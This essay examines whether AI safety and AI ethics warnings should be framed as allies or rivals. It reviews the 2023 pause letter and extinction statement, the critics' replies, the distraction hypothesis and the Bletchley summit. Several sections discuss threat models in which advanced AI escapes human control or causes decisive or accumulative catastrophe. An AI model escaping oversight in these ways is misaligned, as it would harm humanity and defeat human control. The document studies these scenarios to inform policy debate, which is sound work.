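# Communicating AI risk: whether to present safety and ethics concerns as allies or as competing priorities

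## The two agendas and the choice of message

Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) reach the public from two overlapping communities. People in AI ethics study harm from systems already in use and ask who holds power over those systems. Their subjects include lending software that gives women lower credit limits than equally qualified men, police use of face recognition, and the treatment of workers. People in AI safety study severe harm from advanced AI, above all the possibility that humans lose control of systems more capable than themselves. The worst outcome they consider is existential, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Both communities distrust AI companies' own precautions and back many of the same policies. For about ten years they have disagreed over whether the two warnings strengthen each other or compete for limited public attention.

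The labels "safety" and "ethics" are imprecise. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) points out that concern for future generations is itself an ethical position, and that bias in police software is a matter of safety for the people it affects. There are also more than two groups, as the title of *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) indicates. The safety community is itself split over superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In the forum debate *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, one participant distinguishes those who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, from those who do not, and complains that an alliance had lumped the two together.

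Many researchers work on both safety and ethics, but fewer work with people from the other side. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, gathered 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keyword. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations joined people of the same category. Yet 51% of these authors counted as "mixed" because their papers used terms from both lists. This keyword test is crude, since a single term from each list makes a paper mixed. Still, both figures can be right, because the first measures who writes with whom and the second measures what they write about. About 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two communities.

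### Two traditions

Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, traces AI safety to the Extropians, an online subculture of technological optimists who shared a mailing list in the 1990s. Its members included Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a superintelligent machine could turn out so well or so badly that research on its goals has to come first. Yudkowsky holds that a superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and cause human extinction. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into engineering tasks, such as stopping a system from earning its reward by a trick, or supervising work too complex for a person to check.

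Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good, supplied many of the field's recruits and some of its funding. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* gives the example of AI Impacts, a group that four organisations with ties to the movement had supported. In 2022, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how likely it was that loss of control over AI would end humanity. The median answer, 10%, was widely cited.

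The roots of AI ethics are more academic: research on algorithmic bias, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other. Its watchwords are fairness, accountability and transparency, and one of its main conferences is named after them. Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers often blame a failure on a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame a social system that carries old inequalities into the software. In the case of the credit limits, a safety researcher might ask how the lender's system came to optimise for the wrong thing. An ethics researcher would want to know who chose the data, whether the customer can appeal, and perhaps whether the lender should use such a system at all.

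The safety and ethics agendas are divided by two underlying disagreements, one about probability and one about values. According to Bristow and colleagues, people on the safety side generally expect that developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while people on the ethics side think the chance of this is negligible or zero in the foreseeable future. People on the safety side also tend to prioritise protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while those on the ethics side tend to prioritise people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Someone could change their mind about the probability without changing their priorities.

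Resolving these two disagreements would not settle how to talk to the public. Extinction could be a real danger and still be a poor topic to open a campaign with, and even a mistaken warning about it might make people more willing to support AI regulation in general.

### The dispute before 2023

*There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016), published in *Nature*, was an early and influential argument that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of deployed systems. Hospitals and courts already used such systems, but there were no agreed methods for assessing their lasting effects on the people subject to them. One example was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always moved those patients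 straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who went on to need further treatment, and the program learned to class them as low-risk.

Crawford and Calo wanted funders to pay for "social-systems analysis", which would follow a technology's effects on everyone it touches, from design to regulation. Their examples make a strong case that researchers had neglected these effects. The examples do not show that fear of superintelligence caused the neglect, and the article does not measure this. Crawford and Calo listed thought experiments about runaway machines among three existing responses to AI, each of which they called valuable but insufficient, and they did not ask anyone to stop thinking about such machines.

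Elsewhere, Crawford more sharply described superintelligence as "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" (quoted in Baum, 2016, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) named the factions "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed a truce based on their common interest in AI.

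In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) went further and called the divide a mistake. They gave each side a selfish reason to take an interest in the other. Policies, research directions and working relationships set up now to address privacy or bias could shape how the world handles far more capable systems. People who deal with today's problems could use the long-term researchers' forecasting and contingency planning. This argument is about research and policy, and leaves open whether a newspaper reader can take in both concerns at once.

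Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, questioned the division itself. They found that people who said "near-term" or "long-term" were combining four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. These can vary independently. For example, algorithms already in use might entrench inequality for generations. A field that thinks in two camps easily overlooks such distant effects of present technology. The terms also lead to misreadings. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with survey evidence that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument never depended on its coming soon.

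They also placed institutions on this map. The AI Now Institute worked on the immediate effects of current systems. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI concentrated on the long-run effects of both current and advanced systems, and Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence covered a wider range than either. The middle ground is useful in public messages because a campaigner can truthfully describe entrenched inequality as both a present harm and a future threat.

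Critics were meanwhile arguing that the public, and not only researchers, was being distracted. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. The scholars thought that the dominant stories, in which AI either takes over or solves everything, distracted people from what the technology could actually do. The three acknowledge that these are expert opinions about narratives. They did not ask members of the public how the stories had affected them.

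In August 2022, the journalist Kelsey Piper brought the quarrel to a general readership in Vox. Her article, *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022), argued that ethicists and alignment researchers (those who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) often work on similar problems. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum under the same headline quotes her comparison with climate science, where researchers who study today's warming don't tend to condemn colleagues who model the worst cases. The reply argues that the comparison is weak because bias is a bounded problem, while a system that escapes control could do almost anything, and because climate policy at least has known remedies. It still agrees with Piper that the two fields should stop fighting.

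That November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently joined OpenAI to work on safety, said in a talk that months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", as Häggström (2024) recounts in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. Aaronson was exaggerating, but the open letters of 2023 soon made the hostility much more widely known.

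### Frames, and what they are supposed to achieve

Communication researchers would call the choice between the two warnings a choice of frame. Druckman (2001) uses the term for the words, images, phrases and style a speaker uses to present information. A politician who discusses a campaign mainly in terms of economic issues, for example, uses an "economy frame", which suggests that economic considerations are the relevant ones.

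Some frames only reword a fact, as when a surgeon speaks of 90% survival instead of 10% mortality. *Framing Theory*, an overview of the field, calls these equivalency frames and contrasts them with emphasis frames, which bring forward different considerations that may each be relevant. Messages about extinction and bias differ in emphasis because they raise different considerations. This complicates any test of the two messages, because a listener who responds more strongly to one may be responding to its content rather than its wording. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in their review of the psychology of framing, consider among other questions whether framing effects threaten people's autonomy or are a rational response to content.

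Coalition framing presents safety and ethics concerns as parts of one cause, with shared remedies or shared opponents. Priority framing presents one set of concerns as the one that deserves attention first, or instead of the other. Suppose a legislature is debating a bill that would make AI developers pay for an independent audit before they release a system. A coalition message might run:

> The companies whose unchecked software rejects job applicants are also racing to build machines they may not be able to control. The audit bill holds them accountable for both.

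A priority message for the same bill might run:

> Extinction, unlike an unfair decision, can't be reversed. We should pass the audit bill to slow the race to uncontrollable AI, and we can fix the rest afterwards.

An ethics campaigner could reverse the second message, urging the bill for the sake of the job applicants and dismissing extinction as science fiction. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whom Häggström quotes, gave a milder version when he called replacement by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias, but added in the same sentence that people must confront bias urgently. Häggström, whose own sympathies are with safety, finds that calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. That may well be true of explicit calls, but Bristow and colleagues record that some on the safety side have dismissed ethics concerns as "pet issues", which has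 much the same effect as telling the other side to step back.

Which message works better depends on whether a campaign is seeking concern, salience or mobilisation. Concern is what people think about an issue, and salience is how important they think it is compared with other issues. Mobilisation means moving people from concern to action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

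American polls from the autumn of 2026 show that widespread concern about AI did not make it a top issue for voters. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of adults held that view. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. These answers show no conflict between the two agendas, but respondents did not have to choose between them. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) described a survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI, and Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war.

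Mobilisation is harder to measure with a poll. EconoTimes also cited a finding that 72% of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their own community, but a campaigner can infer little from that about how many of them would turn up at a planning meeting. A message that frightens people about extinction could raise concern and still leave them with no idea what to do. One about a local data centre might bring out people who were already worried without raising concern.

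### Four claims in one complaint

The distraction hypothesis is that attention to existential risk reduces attention to, or action on, present harms. It combines four claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

One claim is that people who hear about extinction risk come to worry less about bias or surveillance. Survey experiments can test this fairly directly by showing different messages to randomly assigned groups and comparing their answers, and researchers have since run some. These experiments can't measure which stories editors put on the front page.

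Media and political attention is a separate matter, because newspapers and legislatures have limited room. The evidence has to come from counts of articles, hearings and laws before and after a burst of extinction talk, along with some estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Critics say that AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room", a phrase Häggström quotes in order to question the assumption behind it. If the total attention for AI's effects on society is fixed, every gain for safety is an equal loss for ethics. If talk of extinction draws new attention to the whole subject, some of it may spill over. The change in attention to ethics equals the change in the total minus the change in attention to safety:

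Δ ethics = Δ total − Δ safety

Suppose newspapers print 100 more articles on extinction. If their total coverage of AI's dangers grows by 130 articles, coverage of ethics has grown by 30. If the total grows by only 60, coverage of ethics has fallen by 40. Häggström rightly treats the direction as an empirical question, because a rise in extinction coverage alone doesn't show whether ethics coverage has risen or fallen.

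The two sides also disagree about money and staff. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers see the safety side as better organised and better at recruiting students and placing sympathisers in influential posts. Some on the safety side dispute that there is an imbalance. Grant records and hiring data could show which side has more, but a side can have more without having diverted it from the other. A donor who gives because of a philosophical view about the far future might never have paid for a fairness audit. It is more plausible that one side gains at the other's expense when a graduate student could have entered either field, or when officials must divide a government research budget between the two.

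The remaining claim is that companies may profit from talk of distant danger. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an earlier version of the paper by Bristow and colleagues, argues that such talk can steer regulation in the companies' favour, make their jobs sound important to recruits, and encourage investors by supporting the belief that AI will be extremely powerful. The evidence to look for would be lobbying records and the detailed terms of the rules that companies endorse. Academics and campaigners who raise the alarm in good faith may serve those interests without meaning to. Companies could profit in these ways even if present harms attracted more public concern, press coverage and funding. Their profit would not show whether the danger is real, since a company can make money from a correct warning.

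## The open letters of 2023 and the replies to them

The disagreement reached a wide public in the spring of 2023, as technology companies hurried to match OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. The public debate began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology. The institute asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. It wanted labs and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules. It also called for new regulators, liability for harm from AI, and watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real.

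Loss of control was only one of the dangers in the letter. In four rhetorical questions, the institute asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop minds that might replace humans, and risk losing control of civilisation. This is a loose form of coalition framing, because the institute listed misinformation and unemployment alongside human obsolescence and blamed them all on a reckless race between labs.

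The main demand matched that list poorly. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that a pause would not stop anyone from using systems already on the market. A bank whose lending software treated women unfairly could have kept using it for the full six months. The proposals on auditing and liability might eventually have affected that bank, but the letter's title and opening line were about the pause.

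In its newsletter, the Future of Life Institute named the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari as signatories of the letter. Elon Musk had also signed, but Reuters named him in its headline, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. More than 1,800 people had signed by 31 March, and the total later passed 31,000.

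### The reply from the Stochastic Parrots authors

That same day Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had a particular reason to respond, because the institute had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as *Stochastic Parrots*, as evidence that AI poses profound risks.

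The four wanted regulation that would make companies label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for their products' output. They also wanted the people AI already affects to have a say, including gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of generative systems. They openly framed the issue as one of priority, writing that the focus of concern "should not be imaginary 'powerful digital minds'" but the practices of the companies that claim to build them.

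They also said that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. They were right about exploited workers and the taking of data, which the institute did not mention, but they overstated their case on synthetic media. The institute had raised propaganda and proposed watermarks, an idea the four welcomed in their own reply. Still, it had asked whether people *should let* machines spread untruth, as though machines were not already doing so.

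Their most distinctive objection concerned agency. They argued that phrases such as "digital minds" lead people to imagine a sentient being behind the text. Readers then trust the output too much and hold the product responsible instead of its builder. They saw the same problem in the institute's advice that society should have time to "adapt", which treats the race between labs as outside anyone's control when it is a series of decisions that companies make for profit.

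The institute had a partial defence, because its letter did not excuse companies. It had called for liability and written that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a line that Gebru and colleagues quoted with approval, adding that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not make the decisions either. The complaint about wording still stands, although Gebru and colleagues did not measure whether talk of digital minds makes readers blame companies less. A safety campaigner could meet that complaint without giving up the warning by writing, for example, "This company is building a system it may be unable to control", which states the danger and makes clear who is responsible.

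### One sentence about extinction

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger of AI wiping out humanity, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a short preamble, the center wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct text might make this easier. It also wanted experts who held that concern to know how many others did.

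The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Other signatories included Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Marian Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI.

The sentence is harder to classify than the pause letter. It uses the phrase "a global priority", not "the first priority", and puts extinction "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, so strictly speaking the signatories ranked nothing below it. But the statement mentions no present harms from AI, such as bias, surveillance and misinformation, so someone who read only that sentence would not learn about them.

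The omission was deliberate. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center called it crucial to address the harms that people around the world were already feeling. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks and said governments should "also" confront the threat to human existence. This is coalition framing, but the center put it in the press release, which fewer people would read than the statement. A single sentence can gather signatures from people who disagree about nearly everything else, and each added clause would probably have lost some of them. The drawback was that critics judged the campaign by those 22 words.

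The statement also made no specific request of the executives who signed it, unlike the pause letter, which had called for labs to stop some of their work.

### The editorial in *Nature* and the charge of speculation

In June, *Nature* published the reply with the largest scientific audience, an unsigned editorial headlined *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It is priority framing from the ethics side, and is stronger than the Stochastic Parrots reply in one respect: its headline is a demand that the other side stop talking. Price (2024) quotes its main lines in *Big bang, low bar*. The editors compared talk of extinction to "a magician's sleight of hand", called it fearmongering, and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks" and action to contain them. Academics they had spoken to felt the same way. In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford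 Internet Institute, had already urged readers to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to attend to today's problems.

Such phrases reflect a substantial complaint about evidence. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers object that their opponents assign probabilities to catastrophe without data, rely on faulty comparisons with nuclear weapons, and seldom describe how AI would cause extinction.

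Price, a Cambridge philosopher, replied that a danger can be uncertain and still deserve attention. The more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency departments test many people with mild chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one patient with a failing heart is so much worse. Criminal courts make the opposite choice and let some guilty people go in order to convict fewer innocent ones. In both cases the burden of proof falls on the side whose mistake would do more harm. Price argues that on extinction, the burden falls on those who want to set the subject aside, and that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to meet it.

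Price's main case history is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Managers had overruled engineers who warned that cold weather could cause the rubber seals in the booster rockets to fail. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while its engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100 per launch. For a technology that might threaten everyone, Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

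The comparison is looser than it looks, since a rate per flight does not translate into a limit for something that can happen only once. And if one applies the principle as plain multiplication, it soon becomes unmanageable. The highest tolerable probability would be

p = tolerable expected loss ÷ size of the loss

NASA's target for a crew of seven implies an expected loss of 0.00007 lives per launch. For a technology that could kill all eight billion people, the same expected loss would require the probability of killing everyone to be below about 1 in 114 trillion. No technology could meet that standard, and anyone could use it to block any technology by imagining a large enough disaster.

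Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price concedes that the worry is reasonable but thinks it doesn't apply here, because the probabilities that experts give for AI catastrophe, such as the 10% median in the AI Impacts survey, are far from tiny. That answer works only for someone who already gives those estimates some weight, and the critics' complaint was that the estimates have no basis. Price replies that risk managers always have to work with rough expert judgement, and that the engineers who warned about *Challenger* had no large trials to draw on either. But those engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has designed a superintelligence. Price more or less admits this when he says that the link between experts and danger is less direct in the case of AI.

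I think his argument defeats the instruction to stop talking about the danger. To justify silence, *Nature* would have needed confidence that the danger was negligible, and well-qualified people disagreed about that. But his argument doesn't establish how much emphasis anyone should give the danger. A risk can deserve a research programme and an inspector without opening every campaign leaflet, and harms that are certainly happening have an obvious claim to come first there.

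In an earlier version, *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) also mocked the idea that people cannot worry about two things at once, "as though we had to stop walking to chew gum". They gave an example of how the two concerns are connected. If algorithms that keep people hooked on their devices damage mental health, society becomes worse at handling every other threat. This is a fair account of what institutions can do, but the joke is not evidence that newspaper readers can worry about both at once.

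### Who signed, and who gains

*Nature*'s editors also wrote that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Bristow and colleagues quote the editors' further worry that the debate would be left to "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists". The statement's list of signatories made this worry plausible, as did the Musk Foundation's role as a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the pause letter. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter and that the campaign was not aimed at one company.

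Price thinks a good safety procedure filters out attacks on motive unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. Such attacks surely bear a little on the credibility of the chief executives, who were describing the power of their own products. They bear much less on that of Hinton, who had left Google to speak openly about the danger. The critics of *Nature* had interests too, since Price had been academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Connelly was running it when they wrote.

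Much of this quarrel comes from treating two questions as one. The first, about machines and the people who build them, is whether a future system could escape human control. The second, about power, is who gains influence when the head of OpenAI says in public that one could. Price cites Sætra and Danaher as allies in calling for a joined-up approach to short-term and long-term risks, and such an approach depends on separating the assessment of a particular risk from the politics of risk. Someone who does this can support research on loss of control and still refuse to let the labs write the rules.

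According to Bristow and colleagues, some people in ethics would settle for something like an acknowledgment from the safety side that talk of existential risk helps technology companies, and so partly enables the harms those companies cause, even if the risk is genuine. This seems an easy concession, but neither the pause letter nor the statement included it.

Some critics will reject this separation because they hold that deciding which risks to assess is already a political act, so no assessment is neutral. Gebru and colleagues also traced the pause letter to longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology and tied it to visions of enhanced "posthumans", space colonies and trillions of digital people. Bristow and colleagues answer that one can keep the general idea of AI safety and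 reject this particular conception of it. They note that even the critics are unsure how many AI researchers hold such views. An argument for audits is no weaker because one of its supporters hopes to colonise space, though people may still reasonably decline to follow that supporter's lead.

### Earlier work, and the word "schism"

Ethics researchers also resented how their earlier warnings had been treated. Some had spent their careers warning about algorithms but had struggled to get attention or funding, and companies had punished some of them professionally. Then a letter and a one-sentence statement suddenly made the danger of AI news. Hinton made matters worse in a 2023 interview with CNN by saying that his concerns were different from Gebru's, which were not as "existentially serious" (Kasirzadeh, 2024, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*).

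Mitchell, whose work the pause letter cited, told Reuters that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Tegmark replied that citing a researcher means claiming support for one sentence and does not imply that the researcher endorses the letter. He was right about how citation works, but neither his reply nor any of the later replies to the critics resolves the problem that her work was used to support a campaign whose order of priorities she rejected.

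In July 2023 Bender objected to calling the dispute a schism, in a post titled *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*. The word implies that safety and ethics were once united, and makes reunion sound like the natural remedy. Bender also denied that people who fear extinction are natural allies of those who work on present harms. According to Bristow and colleagues, the post claims that concern about alignment has its roots in eugenics, and that elites worry about extinction because they are unlikely to suffer from AI in any other way.

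Bender has a good case that "schism" is the wrong word, because the two fields grew from separate roots and were never united. Roytburg and Miller were still writing of a growing "schism" in December 2025, but a map of co-authorship from 2020 onwards can show that two communities are separate without showing that they were ever together.

Later evidence suggests that safety and ethics researchers ignore each other's work far more often than they attack it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and used a language model to score how much each one engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 32 papers counted as "radical confrontation", meaning efforts to discredit the other field, and these came disproportionately from ethics. Another 59 counted as "critical bridging", in which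 researchers look for shared problems without hiding their disagreements, and this was more common in safety papers.

The large figure may overstate disengagement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the scoring gives the lowest mark to any paper that never mentions the other field, and a technical paper on a fairness metric may have had no reason to mention it. The counts also leave out posts, interviews and social media, where much of the arguing took place.

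This does not settle whether the two groups should work together now, since movements with separate origins often form alliances. But a campaigner who accepts Bender's point would approach ethics researchers as a separate group with its own record and terms, and would not begin by asking them to come back.

### How present harms might build towards catastrophe

The most ambitious reply to the critics is that nobody has to choose between addressing present harms and preventing a catastrophe, because the former may contribute to the latter. The pause letter's footnotes contained a version of this argument. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, borrow the idea of an existential *risk factor* from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond, even if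 it is not an existential risk itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push governments towards weapons capable of ending civilisation even if the war itself might not end it.

Some argue that AI already in use can be a risk factor for existential catastrophe without being as intelligent as a person. Recommender systems that reward outrage spread false information and deepen political division, which might lead the public to handle a pandemic badly or block action on the climate. Rivalry between states over AI could raise the danger of nuclear or biological war and tempt developers to cut corners on safety. Surveillance software could help a repressive government make itself permanent, which would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

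Their diagram of these routes does not put numbers on the arrows, and they call any comparison of the arrows' importance "speculative at best". They also say almost nothing about AI's benefits, so the paper cannot show that AI raises existential risk on balance.

Kasirzadeh, who had signed the extinction statement, developed the idea further. She contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system abruptly overwhelms humanity, with an *accumulative* one. In the accumulative kind, many smaller disruptions wear down institutions until a shock they could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

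Her illustration is set in 2040. Synthetic propaganda has made public argument nearly impossible, hackers exploit household devices, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has removed almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. People who no longer trust any source of information resist efforts to restore order, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

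One objection is that humanity has recovered from collapses of civilisations before. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows that a shock can now reach everywhere, but not that the damage would be permanent, and it is an awkward example because most economies recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting causes. She answers that the complexity is realistic and that regulators should monitor for warning signs. She leaves open where the dangerous thresholds lie and proposes simulations to look for them.

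The accumulative argument partly answers the charge of speculation, because it starts from harms that researchers have documented. But its last step, from a damaged society to one that cannot recover, is about as speculative as the superintelligence it was meant to replace. It deals better with the objection about agency, because the causes are products that companies sell and governments buy, so responsibility stays with people. Kasirzadeh also proposes different remedies for the two kinds of catastrophe, and a campaign could ask for both. For a decisive catastrophe, she recommends central control of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For an accumulative one, she wants many bodies to watch separate sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system.

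Kasirzadeh's account appeals to communicators because it gives them an argument for presenting safety and ethics concerns as allies. It offers a reason to group propaganda with loss of control, which the pause letter had listed together without explanation. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article for general readers published in *TIME* that August, Brauner and Chan similarly suggested that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

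But the argument counts present harms towards catastrophe only if they weaken something large. Mass surveillance and disinformation easily qualify. The harms to an artist whose work a company took, or to a content filterer with post-traumatic stress, probably do not, and Kasirzadeh herself says that not every social risk has existential implications. A message based on accumulation could therefore leave out the people Gebru and colleagues wanted to include. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose paper helped start this line of thought, was among the researchers who complained to Reuters about the pause letter's use of their work. She said that AI did not need human-level intelligence to make existential threats worse, and that there were also "non-existential risks that are really, really important".

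## The Bletchley Park summit and the evidence on attention, money and law

Within months of the open letters, governments were discussing warnings about extinction. On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government brought ministers, company executives and researchers to Bletchley Park for the first global summit on AI safety. Critics said that the organisers had pushed present harms aside. The summit produced a declaration, and the same government programme created a new public institute. The summit therefore offers a way to examine the distraction hypothesis without asking people what worries them.

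### The agenda and its critics

In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, UK government officials defined AI safety broadly, to cover harms to individuals as well as nations, including psychological and economic ones. But they limited the two-day summit to the much narrower subject of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones available. They concentrated on misuse, such as help with a biological attack, and on loss of control. They denied wanting to minimise misinformation, bias or mass automation, and said that existing international forums and national governments could best deal with those.

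This division of labour is reasonable only if the other forums do the work the summit left to them. The government named the G7's Hiroshima AI Process as one of those forums, but Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, accuse it of taking the same narrow view of safety as the summit.

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute and the American union federation AFL-CIO among the signatories. They objected to "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. They pointed instead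 to people "fired from your job by algorithm", unfairly profiled for a loan, or subjected to discredited predictive policing.

The letter objected to both the summit's subject and its guest list. The organisers had limited attendance to about 100 people, and unions said they were not properly represented. That objection would have been fair whatever the subject, since a summit on hiring software could also leave out workers. The signatories argued that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", and did not ask Sunak to ignore those risks. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had made a similar case in 2019.

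On the summit's first day, US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she accepted that some threats could endanger humanity's existence, but she also applied the word "existential" to harms people were already suffering. If a faulty algorithm removes an elderly man from his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, the family of a father wrongly imprisoned because of biased face recognition, and a democracy flooded with disinformation. She concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

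Harris's speech is a clever example of coalition framing because she changed the meaning of "existential" to give present harms the gravity of the extinction warnings, without disputing those warnings. But wrongful imprisonment can destroy a life without threatening humanity, and an official deciding which risks need a treaty still has to distinguish harms to individuals from threats to humanity. Harris also left out a large part of the safety agenda by not mentioning machines escaping control. Her examples of threats to humanity were cyberattacks and biological weapons, both of which involve people misusing AI.

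Participants inside the summit also used the word "existential". Four of the first day's eight roundtables dealt with risks, and one, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, covered effects on society. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), her group concluded that known frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The group on loss of control was more cautious. Its members said that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially evaded human control, but they could not rule out a future threat.

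Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They called fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias "critically important" and said it was urgent to address them. They then set an agenda focused on frontier AI, which was to build shared evidence on its risks and develop policies and safety tests. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* objected that whoever gets attention also gets power, and that well-resourced organisations were already working on catastrophic risks.

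The critics have a good case about this summit's agenda. Present harms had one risk roundtable in four and a sympathetic paragraph, while the programme of work was on frontier risks. But a two-day agenda is little evidence that governments did less about bias elsewhere.

### From safety to security and growth

The institute that Britain founded that month fits poorly with the distraction hypothesis, because it was created largely out of alarm about advanced AI but took on part of the ethics agenda. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four initial priorities for testing models: misuse, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Societal impacts included biased outputs, privacy harms and systemic discrimination.

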